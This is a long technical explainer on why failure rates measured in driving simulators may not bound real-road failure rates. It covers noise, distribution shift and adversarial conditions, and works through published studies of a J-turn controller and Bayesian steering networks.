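# Safety claims for driving controllers trained in simulation, and the assumption of noise-free, same-distribution, non-adversarial data

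## The three assumptions and where they enter a safety claim

An automated car needs a function that turns sensor readings into steering, throttle and braking commands. Engineers call this function a driving policy, or controller, when they obtain it by machine learning instead of writing its rules by hand. Training one takes a lot of driving data, including examples of bad driving. Developers now get much of this data from simulators, which are programs that compute how a virtual car moves, what its sensors would register and how the traffic around it behaves. Engineers build some simulators by hand from three-dimensional models and equations of motion, and train others, known as world models, on recordings of real drives. Both kinds produce synthetic data.

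Developers also use simulators to estimate how safe the finished policy is, because crashes are too rare to count in road tests. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) contains a proof that a system which crashes with a small probability p has a fair chance of looking the same as one that never crashes in any test of about 1/p samples. It also describes an industry proposal to have the software drive tens of billions of miles in a virtual world. A claim such as "fewer than one crash in 100,000 trips" can therefore rest entirely on simulated trips. It applies to the road only if the simulated data are exact, come from the same distribution as real driving and are free of tampering. Safety claims often take these three conditions for granted.

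### From synthetic data to a policy

Behaviour cloning, the simpler of the two common training methods, is supervised learning in which the policy copies an expert's recorded actions. In a simulator, the expert can be another program. In *Scaling Planning for Automated Driving using Simplistic Synthetic Data*, Stoll, Mazzola and colleagues (2023) from Bosch used a rule-based driver model that came with an open-source simulator. The model drove a virtual car through roundabouts and along country roads in about 3,000 sequences (some 730,000 frames), which consumer hardware could generate within hours. Each training example paired a top-down grid of the road, the route and the nearby vehicles with the path to copy over the next three seconds. The training set contained no recordings of real driving. The team then put the network in a test car near Renningen in Germany, where it reached its goal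 safely on more than nine in ten drives when there was little traffic.

Reinforcement learning does not need an expert. The policy acts, a reward function scores the result, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to collect more reward. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) points out that a learner exploring the real environment must visit harmful states to learn to avoid them. In simulation, the policy can crash and learn from it without harming anyone.

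In an early project, *Simulation-Based Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Autonomous Driving*, Osiński, Jakubowski and colleagues (2019) showed that a steering policy trained in CARLA, an open-source urban driving simulator, can drive a real car. The policy received a small image from one front camera, a copy of that image with every pixel labelled as road, road marking or anything else, the car's speed and acceleration, and a route command such as "turn right". It output a steering angle, while a conventional controller held the speed constant. The reward favoured staying close to a reference path, and an episode failed if the car strayed more than five metres from that path or hit something. A typical model trained on about 100 million frames, or some 115 days of driving. The researchers used real images only to train the network that labelled the pixels.

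The team then tested ten kinds of model on a full-sized passenger car in more than 400 drives, with a safety driver ready to take over. The nine routes totalled about 2.5 kilometres, and the car travelled at 15 to 30 kilometres per hour. The baseline model did very well on the team's measure, the share of the distance driven without human intervention, although the training maps covered only about half of the routes. The simulated world had contained no moving cars or pedestrians, so the safety driver had to step in when real traffic required it. The project established that simulation can produce a policy able to steer a real car, but these short, supervised drives could not have shown how often such a car would crash.

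Part of the success came from domain randomization, which varies the simulator's properties at random during training so that the policy tolerates differences from reality. If the training worlds vary enough, the real one may fall within their range. Osiński and colleagues varied the weather and rendering quality, and disturbed the camera image with noise, blur, brightness changes and blanked-out patches. The model they trained with fewer of these variations took less time to train but was the worst of the ten on the road. Varying the car's dynamics (its steering response, delays and target speed) did not help. Both models trained that way drove below standard, perhaps because the random variations poorly matched the real car's behaviour.

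The technique is still in use. *Race to Recovery* (2026) combines it with a model of actuator lag to move a skid-recovery policy from simulation to a small physical car. But the technique only shrinks the gap between simulator and reality. As Tangri and Calliess stress, it does not certify that a particular policy is safe to deploy.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

Developers test a trained policy in two ways. An open-loop test feeds it recorded observations and compares its outputs with the recorded actions, without letting it drive. In a closed-loop test, the policy drives, so its actions affect what it observes next.

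Open-loop tests are cheap and repeatable, and they work with real recordings. But if a policy steers slightly too far to the left, the next recorded frame still shows the car where the original driver had it. According to the survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), open-loop tests therefore don't measure accumulating errors, interaction with other road users, or the ability to recover. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) calls closed-loop testing the more faithful measure of driving quality and adds that it is confined to simulation for safety reasons.

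Open-loop and closed-loop tests can disagree badly. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results for seven driving systems and found no statistically significant relation between how closely a system matched recorded trajectories and how well it drove in closed loop (a rank correlation of −0.36, where −1 would be perfect agreement). The system with the smallest open-loop error had the second-worst driving score. A newer open-loop score, which penalises collisions and leaving the road and rewards progress, predicted closed-loop performance much better, with a correlation of 0.90 across eight systems, though the two scores still ranked some systems differently. These samples are tiny, and the closed-loop scores come from the CARLA simulator.

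Osiński and colleagues compared simulated scores with real drives and found that, among policies that drove decently, the scores were a poor guide to performance on the road. A better guide was an open-loop measure, the average difference between a policy's steering and a human's on recorded drives along the test routes, though the team calls this evidence statistically weak. One plausible reason is that the open-loop measure used images from a real camera, while the closed-loop test used rendered ones. A developer who cannot test an unproven policy on the road has to evaluate it without either real observations or the consequences of its own actions.

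Most published work stops at benchmark scores of this sort. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds many empirical improvements but few formal guarantees. When a safety claim is numerical, it is usually a probability of failure estimated from closed-loop runs. For example, *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) defines it as the probability that a safety measure such as time to collision falls below a threshold under an assumed distribution of traffic, so the result depends heavily on that assumption. The paper uses special sampling methods to reach the rare cases sooner.

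### What each assumption means

The noise-free assumption is the assumption that observations, labels and executed actions in the data are exact. Noise can enter at each of these places:

- Observation noise is a difference between the sensor reading and the world, such as a missed vehicle or a phantom one.
- Label noise is an error in the answer that training copies, or in the score that a reward or a test assigns.
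- Action noise is a difference between the command and what the car did, for instance because the steering responded late.

Data inside a simulator are exact because the simulator can export its own internal state, which makes the noise-free assumption easy to adopt. *Synthetic Data for Deep Learning* (Nikolenko, 2019) contrasts the rough polygons that human annotators draw around objects in photographs with the pixel-perfect outlines that a simulator generates automatically. The assumption no longer holds on the road, where the policy receives readings from a real sensor and its commands pass through real machinery. Osiński and colleagues addressed part of the problem with commands by measuring their test car's maximum steering angle and steering delay and setting CARLA to match.

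Exact labels can also fail to reflect what the developers wanted. In the same project, the reward encouraged the policy to follow straight lines between checkpoints, and the simulator computed this reward correctly. But on one bend the checkpoints were too far apart, so the line between them crossed the curb. The developers noticed the problem only when the real car behaved in a similar way.

Noise that corrupts data differs from noise that developers add on purpose, because the developers know what they changed and keep the correct answer attached to the disturbed input. Training then teaches the policy to ignore the disturbance. Stoll and colleagues randomly flipped pixels in their input grid to imitate lost tracks and false detections. In clean simulation the flipping had no measurable effect, so a team testing only there would have had no reason to keep it. On recorded real inputs it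 made the policy steadier. In stop-and-go traffic, flipping one pixel in a hundred reduced the jump in the plan's end point between successive plans from 1.42 metres to 1.11 metres.

The same-distribution assumption is that training, test and road conditions are drawn from one probability distribution. These conditions include anything that can differ from trip to trip, such as the road layout, the weather, other drivers' behaviour and the car's own response. A distribution shift is any difference between the distribution a policy was trained or tested on and the one it encounters in use. Gahlawat, Karumanchi and Hovakimyan (2025), in *L1-DRAC*, call the assumption central to learning-based methods, expect it to seldom hold in real applications, and give a controller learned in a simulator as an example of where it fails. Two such shifts caused the Bosch policy to fail in road tests, one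 from vehicles standing in a nearby parking lot and the other from variation in the size of real vehicles, until the team added both to the simulation.

The non-adversarial assumption is that nobody has chosen the data or the test conditions to make the policy fail. In an attack on training data, the attacker alters recordings, labels or the simulator before the policy exists, possibly to plant a backdoor. A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when a chosen signal, the trigger, is present. An attack during use leaves the policy unchanged and manipulates the road environment, for example by altering a sign.

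Researchers sometimes take the role of the second attacker themselves. *SADA* (2018) describes an automated search for conditions under which a driving agent in CARLA fails. Such a search is good at finding weaknesses, but its failure rate does not estimate the rate in ordinary driving, because the conditions were chosen for their difficulty. Conversely, an estimate from ordinary driving can understate the failure rate under attack. A condition that arises by chance once in a million trips adds almost nothing to the estimate, but an attacker who knows about it can create it every day.

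### The gap between simulated and real failure rates

An inequality shows where the assumptions enter a safety claim. The policy is fixed, and a trip is the complete record of one drive under its control. S is the probability distribution of trips in the simulator, R is the distribution of trips on the road, and F is the set of trips that end in failure, such as a crash. S(F) is then the simulated failure probability, and R(F) is the real one.

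The total variation distance d(R, S) is the largest difference between the probabilities that R and S give to any one set of trips. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. The inequality is

R(F) ≤ S(F) + d(R, S)

and two lines prove it:

R(F) = S(F) + [R(F) − S(F)]

R(F) − S(F) ≤ d(R, S), because F is one of the sets over which d takes the largest difference.

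Small inaccuracies can add up to a large distance. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) sets out the usual proof for simulators, which sums the simulator's prediction errors over the time steps. A ten-minute trip at ten steps per second has 6,000 steps. If the simulator's distribution for each next step is off by at most one part in a million, the distance between the distributions of whole trips can be as large as 0.006.

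Nobody can measure d(R, S) from simulation alone, because simulated runs are samples from S and carry no information about R, however many there are. The basic guarantees that Vincent, Feldman and Schwager give in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (2023) assume that the simulator matches reality exactly and that the runs are independent draws from one distribution. They write that these assumptions will never hold exactly in practice. Their more cautious version adds a term to the bound on the failure probability to allow for the gap between simulator and reality, but the user has to supply the value of that term. Machine-learning theory has the same difficulty more generally. The bounds in *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) limit the error in a new setting by the error in the old one plus a divergence and a further term, and estimating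 that last term usually takes labelled data from the new setting.

Methods that certify real performance therefore use real data somewhere or assume the size of the gap between simulation and reality. *Validation of Composite Systems by Discrepancy Propagation* (2022) combines simulation models with measurements from every subsystem, but its bounds are still larger than safety-relevant applications typically require. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) reviews methods that need paired trials, in which the same test is run once in simulation and once in reality. Its own method uses simulators to help predict each real outcome, but counts only the real outcomes as evidence. Tangri and Calliess evaluate a new policy using real trips driven by an older, safe policy. A bad simulator means their method needs more real data, but the guarantee still holds.

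### A worked example

Suppose a policy completes 300,000 independent simulated trips without a failure. If its failure probability per simulated trip were p, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − p)^300,000. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/300,000, or 1 in 100,000, which is the 95% upper confidence bound on S(F). Statisticians call this approximation, three divided by the number of failure-free runs, the rule of three.

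If 0.1% of real trips are of a kind the simulator never produces, and it reproduces all the others perfectly, then d(R, S) is 0.001. The bound on the real failure probability becomes 0.00001 + 0.001 = 0.00101, or about 1 in 1,000, which is about 100 times the bound when d(R, S) is zero. Increasing the number of clean simulated runs from 300,000 to three million only lowers the bound to 0.001001.

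The real rate may be far below that ceiling. If the policy handles the unfamiliar trips as well as the rest, the rate stays at 1 in 100,000 or less. If the policy fails on one unfamiliar trip in ten, the rate is at least 1 in 10,000, ten times the bound that the simulated runs seemed to support. The 300,000 runs fit both cases equally well. The method in *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* (Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh, 2024), which gives a related kind of guarantee, has a corresponding limit. It cannot certify any failure level of τ or below if the total variation distance may be as large as τ.

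### Which term each assumption removes

The distance d(R, S) lumps together everything in which simulated and real trips differ. It comes apart if one goes from the simulator to the road in stages. Begin with S. Add the sensor and actuator errors of the real car, and call the result S₁. Replace the simulated world with ordinary driving in which nobody is out to cause harm, and call that R₀. Then admit whoever may be choosing the conditions, which gives R. Total variation distance obeys the triangle inequality (a detour is never shorter than the direct way), so

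R(F) ≤ S(F) + d(S, S₁) + d(S₁, R₀) + d(R₀, R).

The noise-free assumption sets d(S, S₁) to zero, the same-distribution assumption sets d(S₁, R₀) to zero, and the non-adversarial assumption sets d(R₀, R) to zero. The simulated failure rate bounds the real one only if all three assumptions hold.

Read strictly, the same-distribution assumption alone would make all three distances zero, since noise and attacks also change the distribution. Separating the distances is still useful because their remedies differ. A better sensor model reduces d(S, S₁), and a wider range of scenarios reduces d(S₁, R₀). Neither reduces d(R₀, R) much, and that distance is close to 1 if an attacker can, on every trip, create a condition that almost never occurs in ordinary driving.

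Wrong labels and poisoned examples in the training data affect the claim differently. They change the policy, and therefore S(F), before testing begins. The inequality holds whether or not the policy was trained on faulty data. Ordinary label errors tend to show up as extra failures in a closed-loop test, unless the test's scoring contains the same error, as it would have in the curb example. An attacker designs a backdoor to stay hidden in such a test, and S(F) stays low as long as no simulated trip contains the trigger.

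The standard safeguard in machine learning is to test on data held out from training. When the training and held-out data come from the same simulator, this test gives a fair estimate of S(F) and shows whether the policy has merely memorised its training runs. It checks none of the three assumptions, because the held-out runs have the same perfect sensors and the same omissions from the simulated world, and any tampering with the simulator affects both sets of data. Testing under training conditions is nevertheless the usual practice for learned vehicle controllers, according to *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi, 2026).

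Osiński and colleagues ran into this problem with lane markings. The two CARLA towns they used at first have only double lines, and policies trained there did not respond to single ones. Footage from a real road exposed the fault. More held-out drives through the same towns could not have done so, because those towns have no single-line markings.

Simulated tests are still informative, especially when they find failures. In the track experiments of *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), five of eight runs of the scenarios that had failed in simulation were also unsafe, including one collision. A simulated pass was a less reliable guide to the margin of safety. In one scenario, the car's minimum distance was 5.85 metres in simulation but 1.94 metres on its first track run.

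## A stunt-turn controller tested outside its training conditions

In November 2026, Chandra Shekar and colleagues tested a learned vehicle controller under conditions that had been held fixed during its training. The controller performs a J-turn, a stunt in which a reversing car spins 180 degrees and keeps moving in the same direction, now facing forwards. It had succeeded in 90.11% of runs under its training conditions, but it passed 16.9% of runs on a grid of 1,152 simulations. The team attributes nearly all of the drop to the changed conditions, but comparing the two percentages overstates the effect of distribution shift.

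### How the controller makes the turn

Engineers study the J-turn because a fast rotation may let a car avoid an obstacle that is too close for it to stop in time. The manoeuvre has five phases: the car accelerates in reverse, steers hard so that its nose swings round, counter-steers, accelerates forwards and brakes.

The controller, G-Maneuver, outputs a schedule with one fixed command for each phase and a condition for switching to the next, rather than computing a new command at every instant. The two most important conditions are the reverse speed at which the car starts to steer and the heading change at which it starts to counter-steer. The tyres are at the limit of their grip during the spin, so the controller cannot correct a late switch.

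Azdam, Doma and Arab (2025), in *ManeuverGPT*, developed the training method, which uses language models in place of gradient-based learning. One model expands the request, a second proposes the commands and a third checks them against physical and safety limits. The schedule then runs in the CARLA simulator, and the result goes back to the models as written feedback, for instance that the car overshot by 12 degrees and should steer more gently in the second phase. The loop tries to minimise

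L = α₁ × (heading error) + α₂ × (collision) + α₃ × (jerk)

where the heading error is the difference between the final turn and 180 degrees, collision is 0 or 1, jerk measures how abruptly the acceleration changes, and the α's are weights. According to Chandra Shekar and colleagues, all of this took place on dry asphalt from one initial state, over 100 iterations. A car that is still sliding at the end scores as well as one that has settled, provided it points the right way.

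A simulated sedan ended within 10 degrees of a perfect reversal in 90.11% of runs, and a sports coupe did so in 70.57% with the same method. The models were still revising the commands during these runs, so neither figure is the success rate of a single finished schedule of commands.

### Why friction matters

A tyre has a limited amount of grip, which it must share between braking or accelerating and turning. Engineers express this as the friction circle:

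√(Fx² + Fy²) ≤ μFz

Fx is the force along the tyre's direction of rolling, Fy is the sideways force that turns the car, Fz is the load pressing the tyre onto the road, and μ is the friction coefficient. The possible combinations of Fx and Fy fill a circle of radius μFz, so lower friction means a smaller circle.

Suppose braking uses a force equal to half the load on the tyre. With a friction coefficient (μ) of 0.9, the study's value for dry asphalt, the tyre can supply a sideways force of √(0.81 − 0.25), or 0.75 times the load. At 0.6, the value for rain, this drops to √(0.36 − 0.25), or 0.33 times the load. A one-third reduction in friction therefore cuts the force available for turning by more than half, so switching points that suit a dry road could easily be wrong on a wet one.

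### The acceptance test and the grid

Chandra Shekar and colleagues judged each run by criteria independent of the training objective, since a test that reuses the objective also reuses its omissions. Their test has two parts:

- **Completion:** the car turns 180 degrees, give or take 10, while the J-turn controller is active.
- **Recoverability:** during the last half-second before the controller hands back control, the car rotates at no more than 20 degrees per second and its sideslip (the angle between where it points and where it is going) stays within 15 degrees.

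The team then ran every combination of six parameters once, on a road with no obstacles or other vehicles. The acceptance rates below, for four reverse speeds, are calculated from the team's counts.

| Parameter | Values | Runs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Weather (friction) | clear (0.9), cloudy (0.9), fog (0.85), rain (0.6) | 20.1%, 20.1%, 4.9%, 22.6% |
| Wait between placing the car in the scene and starting | 0.5, 2.5, 4.5, 6.5 s | none at 0.5 s, 17.0% to 27.1% at the others |
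| Reverse speed at which steering starts | 6, 10, 14, 18 m/s | 14.6%, 48.3%, 4.2%, 0.7% |
| Heading change at which counter-steering starts | 75°, 90°, 105° | depends on the reverse speed |
| Time of day | day, night | 16.8%, 17.0% |
| Time the run continues after hand-off | 0, 5, 10 s | 16.7% to 17.2% |

The car completed the turn in 215 runs (18.7%), but in 20 of these it was still rotating or sliding at hand-off, leaving 195 accepted runs (16.9%). The most common failure was turning too little. The car turned less than 170 degrees in 666 runs, including 299 in which it turned less than 30 degrees. In another 271 runs, it turned more than 190 degrees. Nothing malfunctioned in any of these runs, so the team treats the problem as one for ISO 21448, the standard on systems that perform inadequately without a fault.

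The effect of the heading threshold for switching depended on the speed threshold. At 10 m/s, between 37.5% and 56.2% of runs passed with each of the three heading thresholds, and switching later helped. At 6 m/s, 43.8% of runs passed with the 75-degree threshold, but none passed with the two later ones. A developer who varied one threshold at a time could miss this interaction. No runs passed in six of the twelve combinations.

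### A score that ranked a useless setting first

By the simulation software's own score, a run succeeded if the turn was within 25 degrees of 180 and the simulator raised no collision flag. The score measured heading over the whole run, including the time after hand-off. 156 runs succeeded by this score and 195 by the other test, but only 80 passed both.

The combination of 18 m/s and 105 degrees had the highest built-in score, at 54.2%, so a developer choosing thresholds by that score would have picked it. However, no run with those settings completed the turn under the acceptance test. The car had typically reached 158 degrees when the controller handed back control, and it coasted through the rest of the turn.

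The score also rejected 115 good runs. It rejected 73 of them only because the simulator had raised a collision flag while resetting the scene, an example of label noise in simulated data.

Coasting also complicates the comparison with the earlier 90.11% result. Azdam and colleagues computed the heading error from the car's final heading, while the new test stops measuring at hand-off. Chandra Shekar and colleagues kept the 10-degree tolerance to make the results comparable, and they attribute the whole fall from 90.11% to 18.7% to the test conditions, but some of it may come from measuring the heading at a different point.

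### How much of the drop is distribution shift

The larger problem is that the grid changes the controller as well as its surroundings. Both switching thresholds are part of the schedule that training is supposed to tune. If training produced a value of 10 m/s, running the car at 18 m/s tests a different schedule, and a failure there is weak evidence about the original one.

In the published counts, 14 of the accepted runs were in fog and none started after the half-second wait. Without those two conditions, only 181 of the remaining 648 runs (28%) were accepted. Runs in rain did no worse than runs in clear weather, and the time of day made no difference, so most of the remaining failures must come from the thresholds.

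There is a case for varying the switching thresholds, since a real car's actuators respond late and the team wanted to know how well the turn tolerates an early or late switch. But the 4 m/s steps are coarse. A car accelerating at 5 m/s² would have to switch 0.8 seconds late to overshoot its threshold by one step.

A safety claim depends on how the controller performs at the thresholds it was trained to use, but the team never reports those thresholds. The speeds of the development runs give only a rough indication. Chandra Shekar and colleagues report a peak of 12.8 m/s and Azdam and colleagues report about 15 m/s, which would fit a threshold of 10 m/s and perhaps 14 m/s. Acceptance at 10 and 14 m/s ranges from zero to 56.2%.

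Suppose the trained thresholds were the best combination on the grid, where 54 of 96 runs passed. The 24 runs that started after half a second all failed, so 54 of the 72 runs with longer waits passed (75%). Of those 72 runs, 18 were in fog and 54 were in clear, cloudy or rainy conditions. Since 54 runs passed, the controller may have passed every run without fog. At worst, if all 14 fog runs that passed used this combination, it passed 40 of the 54 runs without fog (74%). The grid results are therefore compatible with a controller about as reliable as first reported, as long as it starts from a settled state and nobody alters its schedule.

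Every run that started after half a second failed, whatever the other settings, so this result does carry over to the trained thresholds if they are on the grid. The team thinks the runs probably failed because the car was still settling on its suspension after the simulator placed it on the road. That condition is artificial, since a real car isn't placed on the road just before an emergency. But a real car can be pitching or bouncing after hard braking or a bump, and the result is a good reason to test that.

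The fog result has a similar complication, because the car was already rolling at 0.49 m/s when the manoeuvre began, and the team says it can't separate the effect of the fog from that of the rolling start. The rolling start looks like the more likely cause, because friction was almost the same as on a dry road and the schedule switches based on speed and heading, not camera images that fog could obscure.

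The rain result is the hardest to interpret. Based on the friction circle, rain should make the manoeuvre harder, yet it had the highest acceptance rate of the four. The manoeuvre may tolerate a wet road, or friction may have hardly limited the simulated car. CARLA's *Python API reference* for version 0.9.11 states that the weather settings change only the camera images, not the physics. Tyre friction is a separate setting, and Chandra Shekar and colleagues list a value for each type of weather but do not describe how they applied it. In accepted runs, the peak sideways acceleration averaged 17.0 m/s², while a friction coefficient of 0.9 allows about 8.8 m/s². A simulator that computes grip from the weather would allow a cleaner test. *SceneFactory* (2026) describes one that derives friction from the road surface and the depth of water on it, and includes both in the policy's observations.

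### A pass rate is not a failure rate

Even with the thresholds fixed at their trained values, the share of failed runs on a grid would not be the probability of failure in use. Let F be the set of grid conditions in which the controller fails, and let π(c) be the probability that condition c holds when a car on the road attempts the turn. Then

failure rate on the grid = (number of conditions in F) / 1,152

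probability of failure in use = the sum of π(c) over all conditions c in F

The success rate on the grid equals the rate in real attempts if every condition is equally likely, and otherwise only by coincidence. With the best thresholds, the grid's success rate is 56% because a quarter of its runs start after half a second, in an unsettled state. If only 1% of real attempts started that way and everything else stayed the same, the rate would be 74%. If half of them did, it would be 37.5%.

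The measured pass rate depends heavily on which runs are chosen. The team's own search method starts at the extremes of each parameter range, narrows down the boundary between success and failure, and then explores around the successes. Replayed on the recorded results, it needed 631 runs and found 181 of the 195 accepted ones, which gives the same controller a pass rate of 29%.

A grid is better suited to finding failures. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) compares dividing a test budget equally among types of situation with sampling each type as often as it occurs in operation. Equal division exposes a failure sooner when the dangerous type is rare in operation, while operational sampling is faster when that type is common. The J-turn grid exposed the half-second failure because a quarter of its runs tested that condition.

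Turning such results into a failure probability requires an estimate of π. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), which Arab co-wrote, makes this conversion by multiplying each test outcome by the ratio of the condition's probability in use to its probability in the test. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) obtains the probabilities for its scenarios by fitting them to records of human driving. That would be difficult for the J-turn because ordinary drivers almost never perform it.

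The 1,152 runs also amount to only about 192 different conditions, each repeated six times, because time of day and follow time had almost no effect. A run can also be rejected without a crash. A car that turns 165 degrees on an empty road fails the test, but in an emergency it might have avoided the obstacle.

### Two turns in a real car

Chandra Shekar and colleagues also used the simulation to choose the safest conditions for a real test. An instrumented Mini Cooper S performed two J-turns in an open parking lot at about 6 m/s, a speed at which the simulator predicted the turn could succeed. The car turned 179.3 and 170.7 degrees, both within tolerance, and stayed stable.

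The team concludes from these runs that heading change, sideslip and speed-adjusted rotation rate carry over from the simulator to the real car. The evidence for the last two is thin. The car had no sensor for sideslip, so the team inferred it from the heading by assuming that the direction of travel stayed constant. Under that assumption, any car that turns completely around shows a peak near 90 degrees, so the match between 87.6 degrees in reality and about 85 in simulation is almost automatic. The simulated peak rotation rate of 208 degrees per second scales down to about 91 at the real car's speed, but the two real turns peaked at 40 and 128.

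Peak sideways acceleration was 3.5 to 11 times as high in the simulator as in the real car, but the simulated body rolled only about a tenth as much. Higher speed can't explain both differences, because a car that corners harder should lean more. The team suspects that the simulated suspension is too stiff. *R-CARLA* (2025) also found fault with CARLA's standard vehicle physics. With that physics model, simulated go-kart lap times were 5.48 seconds off the real ones, and replacing it cut the error to 1.03 seconds.

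At 95% confidence, two successes in two attempts rule out only failure probabilities above 78%. Both attempts were in a region where the simulator predicted success was possible, so they did not test its predictions of failure. The team proposes real trials in the low-acceptance regions as a next step, which would show whether the simulated failures happen on a real road.

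## A statistical safety guarantee computed in a simulator

The J-turn grid gave a pass rate but no probability of failure, because the testers chose its conditions. If they draw simulated runs at random from a fixed distribution, the share of failed runs estimates a probability, and a formula gives the error margin in advance. *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues, 2019) applies this method to neural networks that steer a car in the CARLA simulator. One network drove perfectly in its training weather, but its estimated chance of a safe drive was only 0.58 when the simulated weather included rain. Each estimate was valid for the mix of weather used to compute it.

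### What the guarantee promises

The study treats a drive as a random path through a sequence of states. Each state records the position and speed of the car and of everything around it. The tester picks a set X of safe states, such as those in which the car is inside its lane, and a time horizon T. The probabilistic safety of a policy is then

η = P(the state is in X at every time step from 0 to T while the policy drives)

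A path that leaves X even once counts as unsafe.

To estimate η, the tester runs the simulator n times and takes the share of safe runs. The required number of runs comes from a Chernoff bound, which limits how far an average of independent results is likely to fall from its true value:

n > ln(2/γ) / (2θ²)

With that many runs, the estimate differs from η by more than θ with probability at most γ, so θ is the error margin and 1 − γ is the confidence. The rule works for any network and any simulator because it uses only whether each run was safe or unsafe.

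For an error of 0.05 at 95% confidence, θ and γ are both 0.05. The logarithm of 2/0.05 is 3.689, and dividing it by 2 × 0.05² gives 737.8, so 738 runs are enough. A claim about crashes would require an error closer to one in a million, which takes about 1.8 trillion runs at the same confidence. At ten seconds each, those runs would total more than half a million years of driving.

Testing a very safe policy takes fewer runs than that figure, because the rule behind it also has to cover policies that fail half the time, whose results vary the most. By the rule of three, three million runs without a failure put the failure probability below one in a million at 95% confidence. Michelmore and colleagues also mention that sequential schemes, which decide when to stop as results come in, may need fewer samples.

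A statistical test run in a simulator bounds only the simulated failure probability S(F), not the distance d(R, S) between the simulator and the road, however few runs the test needs.

### A roundabout in changing weather

The Oxford controllers were Bayesian neural networks, which have a probability distribution over their weights instead of one fixed set. Repeatedly drawing weights from this distribution and giving each resulting network the same image produces a spread of steering angles. A wide spread suggests that the training data did not determine the right angle for that image.

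Nobody can compute the exact distribution for a network of this kind, so the team compared three approximations. Monte Carlo dropout switches off randomly chosen units each time the network runs. Variational inference fits a normal distribution to the weights. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo draws samples of the weights using equations from mechanics, and approaches the exact distribution if it runs long enough.

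All the networks were versions of PilotNet, a steering network from NVIDIA. Each took a 64-by-48-pixel greyscale image from one front camera and output a steering angle from a list. Every training image came from CARLA with the weather set to "clear noon".

In the main test, the car started about 10 metres from a roundabout and had to take the first exit, as CARLA's autopilot had done in the training runs. A run counted as safe if the car stayed within boundaries drawn around the route.

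Monte Carlo dropout was the only method with a perfect score in the training weather, but it did worst overall, so a developer who tested only in clear weather would have picked the wrong network. Its estimated safety was 0.87 across the weathers without rain and 0.58 with rain included. Across all weathers, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo scored 0.766 and variational inference scored 0.91. Variational inference mostly failed by veering into the centre lane of the roundabout. The estimates for all weathers have an error margin of 0.05.

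The same-distribution assumption failed here even within the simulator. As on the J-turn grid, the overall score depends on the share of runs in each condition, which the tester chooses. Suppose that Monte Carlo dropout fails every run in rain and succeeds in 87% of the others. If a third of the runs have rain, its overall safety is 0.87 × 2/3 = 0.58, which matches the published figure. If only 5% have rain, the same network's safety is 0.87 × 0.95 = 0.83, and its failure probability drops from 42% to 17%.

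The mix of weather in the runs can also change which network scores higher. If Hamiltonian Monte Carlo scored 0.766 in all weather, Monte Carlo dropout would beat it whenever less than about 12% of runs had rain. In a city with dry summers and wet winters, the ranking could change with the season.

Michelmore and colleagues use low scores as a guide to what training data to collect next. They expect that retraining Monte Carlo dropout in all weathers would restore its perfect score. That is plausible for the weathers CARLA can render, but the new score would again apply only to those.

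The paper also lists observation noise, along with weather and location, among the changes its framework can evaluate. The mathematics allows for noise because the controller receives a noisy image of the state. However, the paper reports neither a noise level nor a safety estimate for noisy images, so the published estimates apply to CARLA's own images.

### Braking when the network is unsure

The team also used the spread of steering angles while the car was driving. The paper gives the example of an obstacle in the middle of the road that a car could pass on the left or the right. A network that gives both options equal weight and outputs the average will steer straight into the obstacle.

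To detect such cases, the study defines decision confidence as the probability that a network with freshly drawn weights steers within a small tolerance of the chosen angle. The sample-size rule also applies to this probability, with draws of the weights in place of simulated drives. If confidence fell below 0.7, the car slowed down and alerted the driver. If it fell below 0.6, the car braked and prompted the driver to take over. The car also slowed down when confidence was adequate but mutual information, a second measure of uncertainty, was high.

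In the test, the car started 40 metres from a stationary vehicle. Without the stopping rule, the variational-inference network had an estimated safety of 0.00 in conditions that were new to it. With the rule, this rose to 0.90, with a margin of 0.05. In familiar conditions, estimated safety stayed at 1.00 and the car never stopped to hand over control, so the improvement did not come from braking all the time.

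The improvement is large, but the team had set the thresholds after watching how uncertainty rose in simulated approaches to the obstacle. The 0.90 therefore applies to the kind of hazard the thresholds were tuned for. The roundabout tests did not use the stopping rule, so it is unknown whether uncertainty would have risen early enough in the rain for the car to stop.

### Searching for rare failures

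Random sampling takes many runs when failures are rare. To estimate a failure probability p to within a relative error of ε, a tester needs roughly (1 − p)/(pε²) runs. If a failure happens once in 10,000 runs, estimating its probability to within 10% takes about a million runs. About 100 of those runs fail, and the rest add little information.

Rare-event simulation gets more out of each run by searching for dangerous scenarios and then correcting for the search. In its most common form, importance sampling, the tester starts with a base model p₀ that gives the probability of each traffic scenario x. The runs come from a different distribution q, which makes dangerous scenarios more common. Each failure then counts in proportion to how likely it was under the base model:

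estimated failure probability = (1/N) × the sum, over failed runs, of p₀(x)/q(x)

Suppose another driver cuts in sharply on one drive in 1,000 under the base model, and the policy crashes only after a cut-in. The tester makes cut-ins happen in half of 1,000 simulated runs, and 100 runs end in a crash. Each crash has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is 100 × 0.002/1,000, or one crash in 5,000 drives. With ordinary sampling, 1,000 runs would have contained about one cut-in and probably no crash.

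Suppose real drivers cut in on one drive in 100. The true crash rate is then one in 500, ten times the estimate. More simulated runs would not reveal the error, because the tester set the simulator's cut-in rate at one in 1,000.

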